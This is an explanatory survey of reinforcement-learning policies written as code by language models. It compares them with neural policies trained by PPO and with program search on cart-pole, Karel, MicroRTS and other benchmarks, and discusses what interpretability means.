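# Code policies written by language models as readable alternatives to neural agents

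## Policies, programs and what makes one readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats this until the episode ends. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as a game or a lap. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, and learning means finding a policy with a high average return.

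Most current agents use a neural policy, which is stored in the weights of a neural network. A code policy, also called a programmatic policy, is an executable program made up of named variables, conditions and some arithmetic. Researchers were searching for such programs in small purpose-built languages well before language models could write usable code. Since 2023, they have had large language models write the programs, usually in Python. Part of the appeal is that a person can read the program, which is not true in any useful sense of a table of weights.

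### A pole on a cart

The standard toy problem is cart-pole. The *Cart Pole* reference page in Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of test environments, describes a cart on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. At each environment step (one action taken), the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle from upright, and how fast that angle is changing. It can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or 500 steps have passed, so a perfect return is 500.

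A small neural policy for this task might have 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 2 outputs, one for each push. Counting a weight for every connection and a bias for every unit, the layers hold 320, 4,160 and 130 parameters, or 4,610 in all. None has a stated meaning. A training algorithm sets them, and the one that appears most often as the comparison for code policies is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. As Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays it out, PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates for each action taken an advantage $A$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then adjusts the weights to increase

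$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Good actions become likelier and bad ones rarer, but the clipping removes the incentive to move far in a single update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action that had probability 0.5 gains nothing from being pushed above 0.6. Then the agent collects fresh experience and the cycle repeats.

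A code policy for the same task can be one line:

`push right if lean + 0.5 * lean_speed > 0, else push left`

Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right but is swinging back, at a lean speed of −0.2. The sum is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the rule pushes left. This slows the swing before it carries the pole past upright. A rule that used the lean alone would push right here and speed the swing up. In Bytepawn's blog post *Solving the CartPole Reinforcement Learning problem with Pytorch*, the lean-only rule kept the pole up for about 8% of the 500 steps over 100 episodes, against 4% for random pushes.

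Very short rules can solve cart-pole. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) used no language model, only evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones and repeats. In five generations, taking under four seconds on a desktop processor, the search found a rule with two conditions: push right if the lean is above −0.02 and the lean speed is above −0.30, otherwise push left. The rule scored 500, as did a neural network trained for comparison, which had more than 30,000 parameters and took 63 seconds. A reader can calculate by hand that, at the observation worked through above, the *BASIL* rule pushes right while the one-line rule pushes left.

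Cart-pole is a very easy task, and nobody should infer from it that most policies have a two-condition equivalent.

### Where the language model sits

A language model can take part in an agent in quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A language model can choose every action itself, taking the observation as text at each step and producing an action. This leaves no separate program to read. It is also slow. Murphy points out that a standard transformer model conditioning on its whole history needs time proportional to $t$ to produce action $t$, so the total time for an episode grows with the square of its length. A full cart-pole episode would take 500 model calls, whereas a program could compute each action with one line of arithmetic.

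A language model can write the program and then play no part in running it. Ishida, Corrado and colleagues (2024) stress that *LangProp*, their system mainly for simulated driving, needs the language model only while the code is under development. The code that drives the car is plain Python. This report deals mainly with this arrangement because it is the only one in which the program text is the whole policy.

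A program can also call a model while it runs. Ishida and colleagues cite ViperGPT and VisProg, which answer questions about images by composing pre-trained vision-and-language models. A person can read the order of the steps in such a hybrid, but not what happens inside a call such as `find_object(image)`.

In a borderline case, some agents have the model write a snippet of code for the current moment, such as a loop that repeats a movement, then run it and ask the model again. Murphy rightly distinguishes this from a code policy, because the snippet is a plan from the current state, whereas a policy has to supply an action for any state the agent might meet.

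### Write, run, report, revise

Nearly all systems in which a language model writes the program use a version of the same loop. Someone describes the task, the model writes code, a harness runs the code in the environment, and the model revises it after receiving a report of what happened. Each run, which measures the program's average return, is called a program evaluation.

*LangProp* gives a simple example of how a language model can write and revise a policy. The prompt contains the header of a Python function, with the names and types of its inputs and outputs, a description of what the function should achieve, and a template. The model writes several candidates to provide some variety. A test harness runs each one, catches and penalizes crashes, and ranks the candidates by average score. For the best candidates, it puts the old code, the lowest-scoring case and any error messages into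 a new prompt and asks for better versions. In the cart-pole runs, it kept three programs, revised three at a time and asked for three rewrites of each.

The model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Its first attempt at cart-pole scored 9.9 out of 500. After revision it reached 500, and nine of ten runs did so within ten rounds of updates and 10,000 environment steps, while PPO needed around 80,000 steps. The result is real, but the comparison favors GPT-3.5, which had presumably trained on some of the many cart-pole solutions on the web, while PPO started from random weights.

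By late 2026, the same loop could run with far less scaffolding. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results over many steps without human prompting. They gave the agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment. It read the code, wrote a policy, tested it and revised it, and the finished program then ran with no further model calls. On a lunar-landing task, it reached the target return after about 20,000 environment steps, against 2.1 million for PPO. On a two-legged walking task, the gap was much smaller, at 530,000 steps against 633,000. These counts don't include what the agent learned from the source code, which contains the physics and the reward function that PPO has to learn about through trial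 and error.

One choice the loop leaves open is the programming language. A domain-specific language (DSL), a small language with few commands built for one kind of task, keeps programs short but may be unable to express the best strategy. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that its own language, which has no loops, can lead to a program that is interpretable but suboptimal. Python doesn't have this limit, but it also doesn't keep programs short.

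The feedback given to the model also varies, from only a score to error messages, recorded episodes or the environment's source code. Search methods differ as well. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a single prompt, repeated refinement, and AlphaEvolve, a distributed evolutionary system in which a language model generates the variations. Some methods use the model for only part of the policy. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), the generated code sets the policy's structure, and a fitting procedure sets its numerical parameters from demonstrations.

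The last choice, what the program may call, matters more for readability than it may seem. For a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues gave their agent 10 recorded episodes and no chance to practice. It wrote a controller that matched the recordings' average score using kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts an action from the new observation's similarity to stored examples. The controller is a program that runs without the language model, and every line of it may be clear, but its behavior depends on fitted numbers, much as a network's does.

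### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a policy interpretable. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), which gave programmatic policies their modern form, counts any policy a person can express in its chosen small language as interpretable. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) objects that the field has no clear metric, so claims of interpretability depend on the definition each author picks. The term is used for at least four properties, and a program can have one without the others.

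In the weakest sense, a program is readable if a person can read its text. Verma and colleagues print a program that controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car. It uses two of the 29 available sensors. A patient reader can see that it holds the engine near one speed when the car is almost exactly on the center line and near a slightly lower speed otherwise. The reader cannot tell from the text why the constants are 3.97 and 48.79.

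Code is also easy to misread. GPT-3.5's failed first program for cart-pole has a branch for small leans with the comment "take no action", but the next line returns 0, which in this environment pushes the cart left. The environment has no option to do nothing. Since every episode starts with the pole almost upright, the program keeps pushing the cart left until the pole falls. Anyone who trusted the comment would miss the bug. Researchers also misdescribe programs. Shahnazari and colleagues explain their two-condition rule as acting when the pole's angular velocity is positive, although its threshold of −0.30 lets some negative velocities through. Ishida and colleagues call their successful program a PID controller, an engineering formula that reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, but the printed code doesn't accumulate past error. These errors are small,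 and an outsider can catch them by reading the code, which is a point in its favor.

A stronger property is simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what the policy will do for a given observation. The one-line rule takes one multiplication, while the 4,610-parameter network takes 4,480. Programs like the best pole-balancing policy in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) fall in between. That policy estimates the pole's angle one step ahead, raises one weight from 1.0 to 1.8 if the tilt is growing, adds a bias against reversing the previous push, and has separate corrections for a steep tilt and for a cart near the edge. Each line has a helpful comment, but predicting the next push still requires working through all these steps with several tuned constants.

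Kohler and colleagues, following the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, divide simulatability into two tasks, working out a single action and reading through the entire policy. The two tasks can rank policies differently. A deep decision tree is quick to use, because any one observation follows a single path down it, yet the whole tree may be longer than a compact neural network. Size makes both tasks harder. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of 4, arguing that people struggle with large ones, though it acknowledges that deeper programs can perform better.

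Some properties of a program can also be proved. For the one-line rule, one sentence is enough to show that a pole leaning right and falling further right always gets a push to the right, since the sum of two positive numbers is positive. This proof covers infinitely many observations, which testing cannot do. For larger policies, a solver can check the property. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a lunar lander's policy fires the engine downward in any state close to the ground. The lander may crash if the solver finds such a state, while a proof that none exists rules out that failure. A similar query would have exposed the comment bug immediately, because that program pushes left whenever the pole leans slightly right.

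Properties of neural networks can also be proved, and Kohler and colleagues ran verification queries on small ones, but the time required rises steeply with network size. For both programs and networks, a proof about the policy alone covers only which action it outputs. Proving that the pole stays up also requires a correct model of the cart.

The last property is that a person can change the code and get the change they intended. This would matter most to whoever has to maintain the code, and short, legible text does not guarantee it. In mountain car, another toy task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The *BASIL* policy for it has five rules, checked from top to bottom, and *BASIL* describes the policy as completely human-readable. One rule pushes right whenever the car's position is above 0.30. The next pushes left whenever the position is below 0.60. Any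 car that reaches this second test must be at 0.30 or lower, so the test always succeeds, and neither the final rule nor the fallback ever runs. The remaining rules very nearly amount to pushing the car in the direction it is already moving. An engineer who adjusted the velocity threshold in the final rule would see no effect and might conclude that the car was insensitive to it.

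## Searching a small language: learned program spaces and language-model starting points

The dead rule in the mountain-car policy suggests why good programs are hard to find by search. Some edits change nothing, while flipping a single comparison could ruin the policy. Small changes to a neural network's weights usually change its behavior only slightly, so a training algorithm can follow the gradient toward a higher return. Most program text has no such gradient, so although using a DSL narrows the search, researchers still needed a way to guide it.

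### Steering by a trained network

Neurally directed program search (NDPS), a method by Verma and colleagues, starts with a neural network that has already learned to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and looks for a program that acts like it. A person supplies a sketch, which limits the candidates to PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them. The search lists short programs that fit the sketch, tunes their constants to match the network's actions on recorded laps, and keeps the closest match.

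That program then drives a lap. It may get into situations the network never encountered, such as heading for a wall, so the recorded laps don't show what to do there. NDPS therefore computes what the network would have done in each new situation, adds those actions to the data and searches again, repeating the process until the return stops improving.

The resulting programs were slower than the network. On the easier of two training tracks, the program lapped in 1:02 and the network in 54 seconds. On the harder one, Aalborg, the program took 2:39 and the network 1:50. The network's guidance still helped the search. Without it, the search found a program that lapped the easier track in 2:07, but found none within its twelve-hour limit that could finish Aalborg. The if-statements made little difference on the easier track, where programs without any were only 0.04 seconds slower.

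The program's apparent advantage was on new tracks. It finished all four that Verma and colleagues tried, while the network crashed on every one. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simple cause, which is that the program drives slowly. The reward at each step was

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

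where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the center line. They retrained networks with $\beta = 0.5$ in place of 1, which halves the reward for forward speed. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish the easier track, 76% also finished one unseen track and 69% the other. All four that learned Aalborg finished both of its test tracks, and they lapped Aalborg itself faster than the program did. So caution explains much of the program's advantage. It may not explain all of it, since 28 of the 45 retraining runs never learned to finish a lap, while NDPS produced a program that transferred in all three of its runs.

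### Karel and the learned space

Much of the later work uses Karel, a robot in a grid world that Richard Pattis devised for teaching beginners to program. Karel can move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. It can check whether the cell in front, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether there is a marker underfoot. The DSL combines these with `IF`, `IFELSE`, `WHILE` and `REPEAT`, and has no variables or subroutines. A complete program looks like this:

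`DEF run m( IF c( markersPresent c) i( pickMarker move i) m)`

The letters beside the brackets show which construct each bracket belongs to. If there is a marker under the robot, the robot picks it up and moves on. Otherwise it does nothing. A programmer would probably find the same program easier to read in Python.

Unlike the one-line cart-pole rule, Karel programs have a kind of memory. The robot can see the same surroundings twice and act differently, because it has reached a different line of the program. This lets a short program carry out a task in stages.

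Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, tried to make it possible to search this language by gradual improvement. Their system, LEAPS, generates 50,000 random programs without reference to any task and uses most of them to train a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: one compresses a program into a list of numbers, and the other turns such a list back into a program. Each program becomes a point in a continuous space.

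Programs that do the same thing should be close together in the learned space even if their text differs, as with `move move` and a loop that moves twice. LEAPS therefore adds two training terms based on behavior. One rewards the decoded program for taking the same actions as the original. The other trains a separate network to predict those actions from the program's point in the space and the state of the grid.

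LEAPS solves a task using the cross-entropy method. It samples a batch of points, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and shifts the next batch toward the average of the best points. On six Karel tasks, each with a maximum return of 1, LEAPS scored 1.00 on climbing stairs and on escaping a maze, but 0.45 on Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every cell, and 0.18 on CleanHouse, where it must collect markers along the walls of a many-roomed house. A neural policy that saw the whole grid scored 0.90 on Harvester. Trivedi and colleagues attribute LEAPS's low Harvester score to its random training programs, most of which were shorter and simpler than the Harvester solution they wrote by hand.

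*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023) addressed this limit with HPRL, a system that joins up to five programs from the learned space in sequence and uses reinforcement learning to choose each one. The paper also introduced four harder tasks, called Karel-Hard. In DoorKey, the robot finds a key that opens a second room. In OneStroke, it visits every cell without repeating one. In Seeder, it puts a marker in every cell, and in Snake, it chases markers while avoiding its own growing body.

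### Plain hill climbing does better

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, went back to searching programs directly. They represent each program as a syntax tree. A loop, for example, is a node whose branches are its condition and its body. To make a variant, they pick a random node and replace one of its branches with a new one, built by choosing grammar rules at random. Hill climbing tries 250 variants and moves to a better one if it finds any. If none is better, it restarts from a new random program.

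With up to a million program evaluations per run, this simple method matched or beat everything that searched a learned space. All the methods except LEAPS solved the six original tasks, so the differences are in Karel-Hard:

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search in the LEAPS space | Hill climbing on syntax trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
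| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The LEAPS and HPRL scores come from earlier reports, while Carvalho and colleagues ran the other two methods. Their beam search keeps 16 promising points in the LEAPS space, whereas LEAPS follows a single average. Beam search doubled the score on Seeder, so LEAPS's weaker result was partly due to its search method.

The learned space itself also made the search harder. Carvalho and colleagues ran the same hill climbing from 10,000 starting points in each space, and it got stuck at low returns more often in the learned space. For DoorKey, they confirmed that the learned space contained programs scoring above 0.50, but the search had not reached them. Training also did not make the space much smoother than the untrained space of syntax trees. Small changes to a syntax tree preserved behavior about as well as small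 steps in the learned space.

### Starting from programs a language model wrote

Hill climbing still begins with random programs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLM-GS, a system that starts the search from programs written by GPT-4 Turbo instead.

The prompt describes in plain English the Karel world, the robot's actions and perceptions, and the Python features the program must avoid, such as variables and `break`. The user fills in five fields for the task: its name, the map, the starting position, the goal and how the return is calculated. The DoorKey description gives the layout and rewards without suggesting a method. A wall divides the map into two rooms. Picking up the marker in the left room opens a door and earns 0.5, and putting a marker on the goal in the right room earns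 another 0.5.

GPT-4 Turbo had presumably seen a vast amount of Python and very little Karel DSL. Liu and colleagues therefore ask for a Python program first and then for its translation into the DSL. A conventional converter also translates the Python by fixed rules, with the model's own translation as a backup, and a repair script fixes small slips such as a missing bracket. For DoorKey, one of the model's programs amounts to this:

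```
until there is a marker underfoot: step forward, or turn left at a wall
pick it up
turn left
until there is a marker underfoot: step forward, or turn left at a wall
put a marker down
```

The plan is right but the navigation is poor. A robot that turns left at every wall ends up circling the edge of the room, so it can miss a key in the middle. It also never turns right, so it can walk past a door that has opened on that side.

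LLM-GS next runs each program on 32 variants of the task, which differ in details such as the starting positions of the robot and the markers, and averages the returns. If a program scores a perfect 1.0, LLM-GS stops. Otherwise, it ranks the programs by average return and starts hill climbing from the highest-ranked ones.

The hill climbing has one new feature. The number of variants it tries before giving up on a program, $k$, grows as the search goes on:

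$$\log_2 k = (1-r)\log_2 32 + r\log_2 2048$$

Here $r$ rises from 0 to 1, and the exponent rises from $\log_2 32 = 5$ to $\log_2 2048 = 11$. So $k$ starts at $2^5 = 32$, reaches $2^8 = 256$ at $r = 0.5$, and ends at $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. The search around the starting program is brief at first because a good one may need only a small repair.

How fast $r$ rises depends on $n$, the number of programs tested so far, and $N$, the maximum allowed:

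$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sin\left[\left(\frac{2\log n}{\log N}-1\right)\frac{\pi}{2}\right]\right)$$

With $N$ at one million, $r$ reaches 0.5 after 1,000 programs. After 100,000 it is 0.93 and $k$ is about 1,550, so a search that uses its whole budget spends nine tenths of it with $k$ near its maximum. The exact curve doesn't seem to matter. Liu and colleagues tested eight versions, replacing the logarithms and the sine with linear functions in every combination, and found no significant difference. A fixed $k$ was less reliable, because 32 suited CleanHouse while 2,048 suited DoorKey.

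### What the starting programs were worth

Liu and colleagues tested LLM-GS on all ten Karel tasks, with a limit of one million program evaluations. Each evaluation covers all 32 variants, so the limit allows 32 million episodes. They repeated LLM-GS and plain hill climbing 32 times each, and the older methods five times.

DoorKey gave the clearest result. LLM-GS solved it within about 500,000 evaluations, while none of the other methods had converged at one million. The older methods got stuck at a return of about 0.5 with programs that only fetched the key, which needed a whole second stage before their return could rise. The language model's programs also started at about 0.5, but they already had a second stage and needed only better navigation to improve.

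Carvalho and colleagues list the grammar's probabilities. Multiplying them along the branches gives a chance of about 1 in 1.4 million of randomly generating the exact loop in the program above, written with `WHILE` and `IFELSE`, and the program uses that loop twice. Many other loops would work, and hill climbing can build one in steps, but the figure gives an idea of what the language model contributes by writing the loop directly.

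Asking for Python first also helped. On Snake, 30% of programs were valid when the model wrote directly in the DSL. Python alone raised this to 88%, and Python followed by a DSL translation raised it to 99%. But with all three prompts, the best program for Snake scored only 0.09, which means it reached fewer than two of the 20 markers on average.

The quality of the starting programs varied widely by task. Before any search, the model's best program averaged 1.00 on StairClimber, FourCorners and TopOff, so these tasks hardly needed a search. It averaged 0.95 on Harvester, 0.63 on DoorKey and 0.29 on CleanHouse.

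A weak start could still be useful. The model's programs beat random ones on every task, and on Snake, LLM-GS started at 0.09 but finished significantly ahead of plain hill climbing. It finished significantly ahead on eight of the ten tasks, all but Harvester and CleanHouse. Plain hill climbing had already scored 1.00 on those two in Carvalho and colleagues' runs, so LLM-GS could only improve on its speed. LLM-GS had an early lead on Harvester, but its lead on CleanHouse disappeared as soon as the search began. The evidence for CleanHouse is mixed, however, because the model's programs did speed up the search there in a separate test that used the growing $k$ for both kinds of start.

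Liu and colleagues also tried having the model revise its own programs on DoorKey, without the search. They gave it four kinds of feedback, ranging from a list of its earlier attempts to a trace showing which line was running at each step. In one example, the trace helped the model improve a program's score from 0.5 to 0.81 by adding a check for an opening on the right, which gets the robot through the door. On average, however, improvement stalled after two rounds. The model could write only 160 programs, in five rounds of 32, while the search could try hundreds of thousands. The experiment also used a 2024 model. In *Code to Control* (2026), a newer system found a controller for the video game Pong after seven model calls and 25,312 environment steps.

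### Had the model seen the answers?

Liu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that GPT-4 Turbo had memorized solutions to these tasks. The model's training data ended in December 2023, and the first full solutions to the Karel-Hard tasks came out in 2024. When they asked GPT-4 to list the tasks in the LEAPS and HPRL papers, it got only the maze roughly right. LLM-GS was again more efficient than plain hill climbing on two tasks they invented, one about collecting a jagged trail of markers and one about filling only the cells away from the walls.

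The dates rule out memorized solutions only for the four hard tasks. Trivedi and colleagues published solutions to the original six tasks in 2021, including all three that the model solved without any search. Asking a model what it remembers is a weak test, because it may reproduce a solution without being able to name the paper it came from. The new tasks are much better evidence, since no solution to them existed. The model may still have benefited from the many Karel exercises on the web, but general familiarity with a language is a legitimate advantage, and LLM-GS is designed to use it. LLM-GS also did better than plain hill climbing on three tasks in Minigrid, a different grid world with its own DSL.

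### The same idea in competitive games

Sadmine, Baier and Lelis (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Language Models Speed Up Local Search for Finding Programmatic Policies*. They prompt GPT-3.5 for five programs, one at a time, with feedback after each on how it played, then start a hill-climbing search from the best one. They tested the method on three two-player games.

One of these games, Poachers & Rangers, is trivial for a person to solve. The rangers win if they defend every gate that the poachers attack, so the best program lists all 60 gates. This is hard for search because it looks for a program that beats one opponent at a time. Against poachers who attack gate 1, the shortest winning program defends only gate 1. GPT-3.5 often added gates 2 and 3, and the system covered all 60 in fewer than 20 games.

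MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and train armies, is a more serious test. On a 32×32 map, the best search without a language model needed about ten times as many games as the search that started from GPT-3.5's programs to reach a win rate of around 60%. GPT-3.5 could write winning programs only in the early rounds, when its opponents were weak. Its later programs lost but were still good starting points for the search.

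Sadmine and colleagues then tested where the benefit came from, using the smallest MicroRTS map. They replaced the names in the DSL with meaningless ones, so that `hasNumberOfUnits` became `b1`, but kept the explanation of what each function does. The benefit disappeared, and the system did worse than two of the three searches that used no model. GPT-3.5 evidently relied more on the names than on the explanations. Removing the feedback between attempts also eliminated the benefit. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings, since five attempts with feedback may be enough to find a good starting point even if further revision by the model alone brings no improvement.

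Memorization is an unlikely explanation. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before the two simpler games were published. Some programs in an older version of the MicroRTS language were online, but none runs in the version that Sadmine and colleagues used.

Later work has built on both test beds. *InnateCoder* (2025) uses language models to supply reusable pieces of program, called options, for Karel and MicroRTS. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) trained a decision transformer, a network that generates sequences conditioned on a desired return, on the 50,000 LEAPS programs. It compared this network with LEAPS, although plain hill climbing had outperformed LEAPS on the same tasks two years earlier.

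### Comparisons with neural guidance and neural policies

On Karel, searches that start from programs written by a language model clearly outperform searches in the neurally learned program spaces of LEAPS and HPRL. Hill climbing from random programs also outperforms them, so the language model's contribution is only the gap between LLM-GS and plain hill climbing. That gap is large on DoorKey and small or absent on CleanHouse.

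None of these studies compared NDPS with a language-model method on shared tasks. Verma and colleagues used TORCS and three toy control problems, Liu and colleagues used Karel and Minigrid, and Sadmine and colleagues used three games. *LangProp* and NDPS both have results on cart-pole, but that task is too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones. TORCS programs, unlike Karel programs, also depend on constants such as 48.79, which NDPS can fit by copying a neural network but a language model has little chance of guessing. Liu and colleagues doubt that their own method, LLM-GS, would suit low-level motor control.

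Neither LLM-GS nor Sadmine and colleagues' system was tested against neural policies. On Karel, neural policies are stronger than the early results suggested. Trivedi and colleagues had found that LEAPS programs for StairClimber and Maze still scored 1.00 when the grid grew to 100×100, while neural policies fell to almost zero. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local perceptions as the programs, plus its last action, and trained it with PPO. It scored 1.00 on StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorners, on both small and large grids, while LEAPS scored only 0.21 on the large version of TopOff. On Harvester, the network scored only 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one. Rajabpour and colleagues did not test the Karel-Hard tasks, where the language model helped most. For MicroRTS, Sadmine and colleagues point to the game's 2023 competition, in which a neural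 policy did better than programs on small maps but worse on large ones.

Rajabpour and colleagues also built a maze meant to favor programs, with so few walls that wall-following no longer works. They used FunSearch, an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variants, with the open model Qwen 2.5-Coder. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores outward from the start, which scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 maps. PPO, using a network with memory, averaged about 0.1 on each. The comparison is uneven, partly because it sets one FunSearch run against 30 PPO runs. The breadth-first search program also requires an agent that can jump between distant cells, so a robot that has to move from cell to cell could not use it as written.

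## Rewriting a policy from feedback and tuning its numbers

When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo revise its own Karel programs, the programs stopped improving after two rounds. Newer models have gone much further with the same method, usually in Python. They repeatedly revise a single program rather than keeping a population of programs, as evolutionary search does.

*Code to Control* gives a favorable example from Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball back. An early policy written by Claude Haiku 4.5 steered the paddle toward the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. The policy lost with a return of −8. The model then received a record of the game, in which the paddle repeatedly reached the ball late. It changed the target to the ball's predicted height five ticks later and cut the tolerance to 4 pixels. The revised policy won the next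 game with a return of +18.

Revisions often make a program worse. Across 360 Atari episodes in *Code to Control*, 72% scored below the best earlier program in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the episode just before. None of the programs crashed. The model had replaced working logic with something worse, so the system has to keep a copy of the best program so far.

Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, measured the benefit of this precaution. Their system, R2PO, revises the numbers in a small fixed policy instead of its code, but the diagnosis works the same way. On an inverted pendulum task, a version that kept only the revisions that helped averaged about 380, while one that accepted every revision averaged 141. They also found that showing the model more evidence can make its revisions worse. When it saw the best, worst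 and median episodes of a cart-pole policy, it tended to repair the worst one even if the policy usually worked. They call this salience bias, and it accounted for 76.6% of the revisions that lowered the score. R2PO therefore shows only the median episode, along with averages over all 20 episodes, and tells the model to leave a strong policy mostly alone.

### PromptPO, step by step

In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) tested how far this kind of revision can replace reinforcement learning. Their system, Prompted Policy Optimization (PromptPO), uses Gemini 3 Pro.

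The prompt contains Python code describing the observations, the available actions and the reward function, but not the dynamics, which are the rules for how an action changes the environment's state. Gemini first writes a small class that summarizes an episode with statistics it chooses, such as the lowest or average value of a quantity that affects the reward. These statistics might explain why a policy failed, which the return alone doesn't.

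Gemini then writes ten candidate policies. PromptPO runs them all and picks the one with the highest return. Gemini receives that policy's code, returns and statistics, and writes a three- or four-sentence reflection that must begin by comparing the policy with earlier attempts. The next prompt contains the best policy from every earlier round with its reflection, and Gemini writes ten more policies. If a program crashes, Gemini gets the error message and fixes the code.

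Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill ran PromptPO on 19 environments. They also trained neural policies for each environment, usually with several standard algorithms, and compared PromptPO with the best one. PromptPO matched or beat that baseline in 15 environments and needed at least ten times fewer environment steps in 11. Some of the figures below come from their blog post of the same title.

| Environments | Number | PromptPO against the best neural policy |
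|---|---|---|
| NoiseWorld (random grids) | 5 | Matched on all five with far fewer steps, but neither method solved two of them |
| Point Maze | 1 | Matched with 7 times fewer steps |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 4 | Matched on three with over 7 times fewer steps, and won on one |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | 6 | Lost on four, and held its own on Reacher and Swimmer |
| Insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns, merging traffic | 3 | Matched on lockdowns with over 60 times fewer steps, and won on the other two |

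Two of the 15 successes are ties in which both methods failed, so 13 is a better count of the tasks where PromptPO was a useful substitute. The three tasks in the last row are also simulations, although the paper calls them real-world control.

PromptPO wrote proportional controllers, which push back in proportion to the error, for both the Meta-World and MuJoCo robotics suites. In Meta-World, an action sets how far the robot's hand moves, so "move the hand toward the handle" translates directly into such a controller. PromptPO found its best policy there after at most a few rounds of feedback. In MuJoCo, an action sets the torque, or twisting force, at each joint, and nobody has an equally simple description of the knee torque that keeps a hopping robot upright.

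PromptPO produced worse final policies with five candidates per round, and with 20 it used more environment steps because it had to run every candidate.

### Grids that nobody had seen before

Gemini's training data presumably includes a great deal about Meta-World and MuJoCo. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill designed NoiseWorld to remove that advantage. Each board is a random 10×10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 100 steps to reach the bottom right, for a reward of 1,000. Each step subtracts 1. Some cells are blank, some are walls, and some are sticky, so an attempt to leave succeeds only with probability $p$. A fourth kind sends the agent back to the start if the attempt fails, and a fifth ends the episode with a penalty of 1,000.

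The program receives the agent's position and the whole board as a grid of numbers, but neither the program nor Gemini is given the meaning of each number. Gemini wrote programs that work this out. They estimate from experience how moves turn out and use a standard planning algorithm to choose each move.

One of these algorithms, value iteration, gives each cell $s$ a value $V(s)$, the total reward the agent can expect from there on. It repeatedly updates every cell using

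$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r + V(s')\big]$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the estimated chance that action $a$ leads to cell $s'$, and $r$ is the reward on the way. Once the values settle, the agent takes the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose a sticky cell has $p = 0.25$. Leaving it takes four attempts on average, three more than leaving a blank cell, so a detour that adds two steps is worth taking. Dijkstra's algorithm, which Gemini used in other programs, finds the path with the lowest total weight, and it can handle this cell by giving it a weight of four steps. Cells that send the agent back to the start are harder, because the number of steps lost in a failure depends on how long the agent needs to return. If such a cell is ten steps from the start and has $p = 0.5$, getting past it takes 12 steps on average. Value iteration accounts for this automatically.

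PromptPO found its best NoiseWorld policies in the first round, before Gemini had seen any results, so the learning must have happened inside the programs as they ran. These programs are also readable only in a limited sense. Each line may be textbook material, but the program repeatedly updates about 100 values before each move, so nobody could work out its next move by hand.

On the two unsolved boards, reaching the goal earns a bonus only if the agent has first visited two special cells in the right order. Otherwise, the episode ends with no bonus. Neither Gemini's programs nor the neural policies discovered this condition. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill described it in the prompt, PromptPO came close to the best possible return. The prompt is a convenient way to give an agent a hint, but the need for one shows that PromptPO did not solve the exploration problem.

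### Is it fair to compare a pretrained model with learning from scratch?

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill say the comparison is deliberately unequal, since only Gemini has knowledge from earlier training. They want to know how much of that knowledge can replace experience, and they note that an engineer choosing a method can use a pretrained model.

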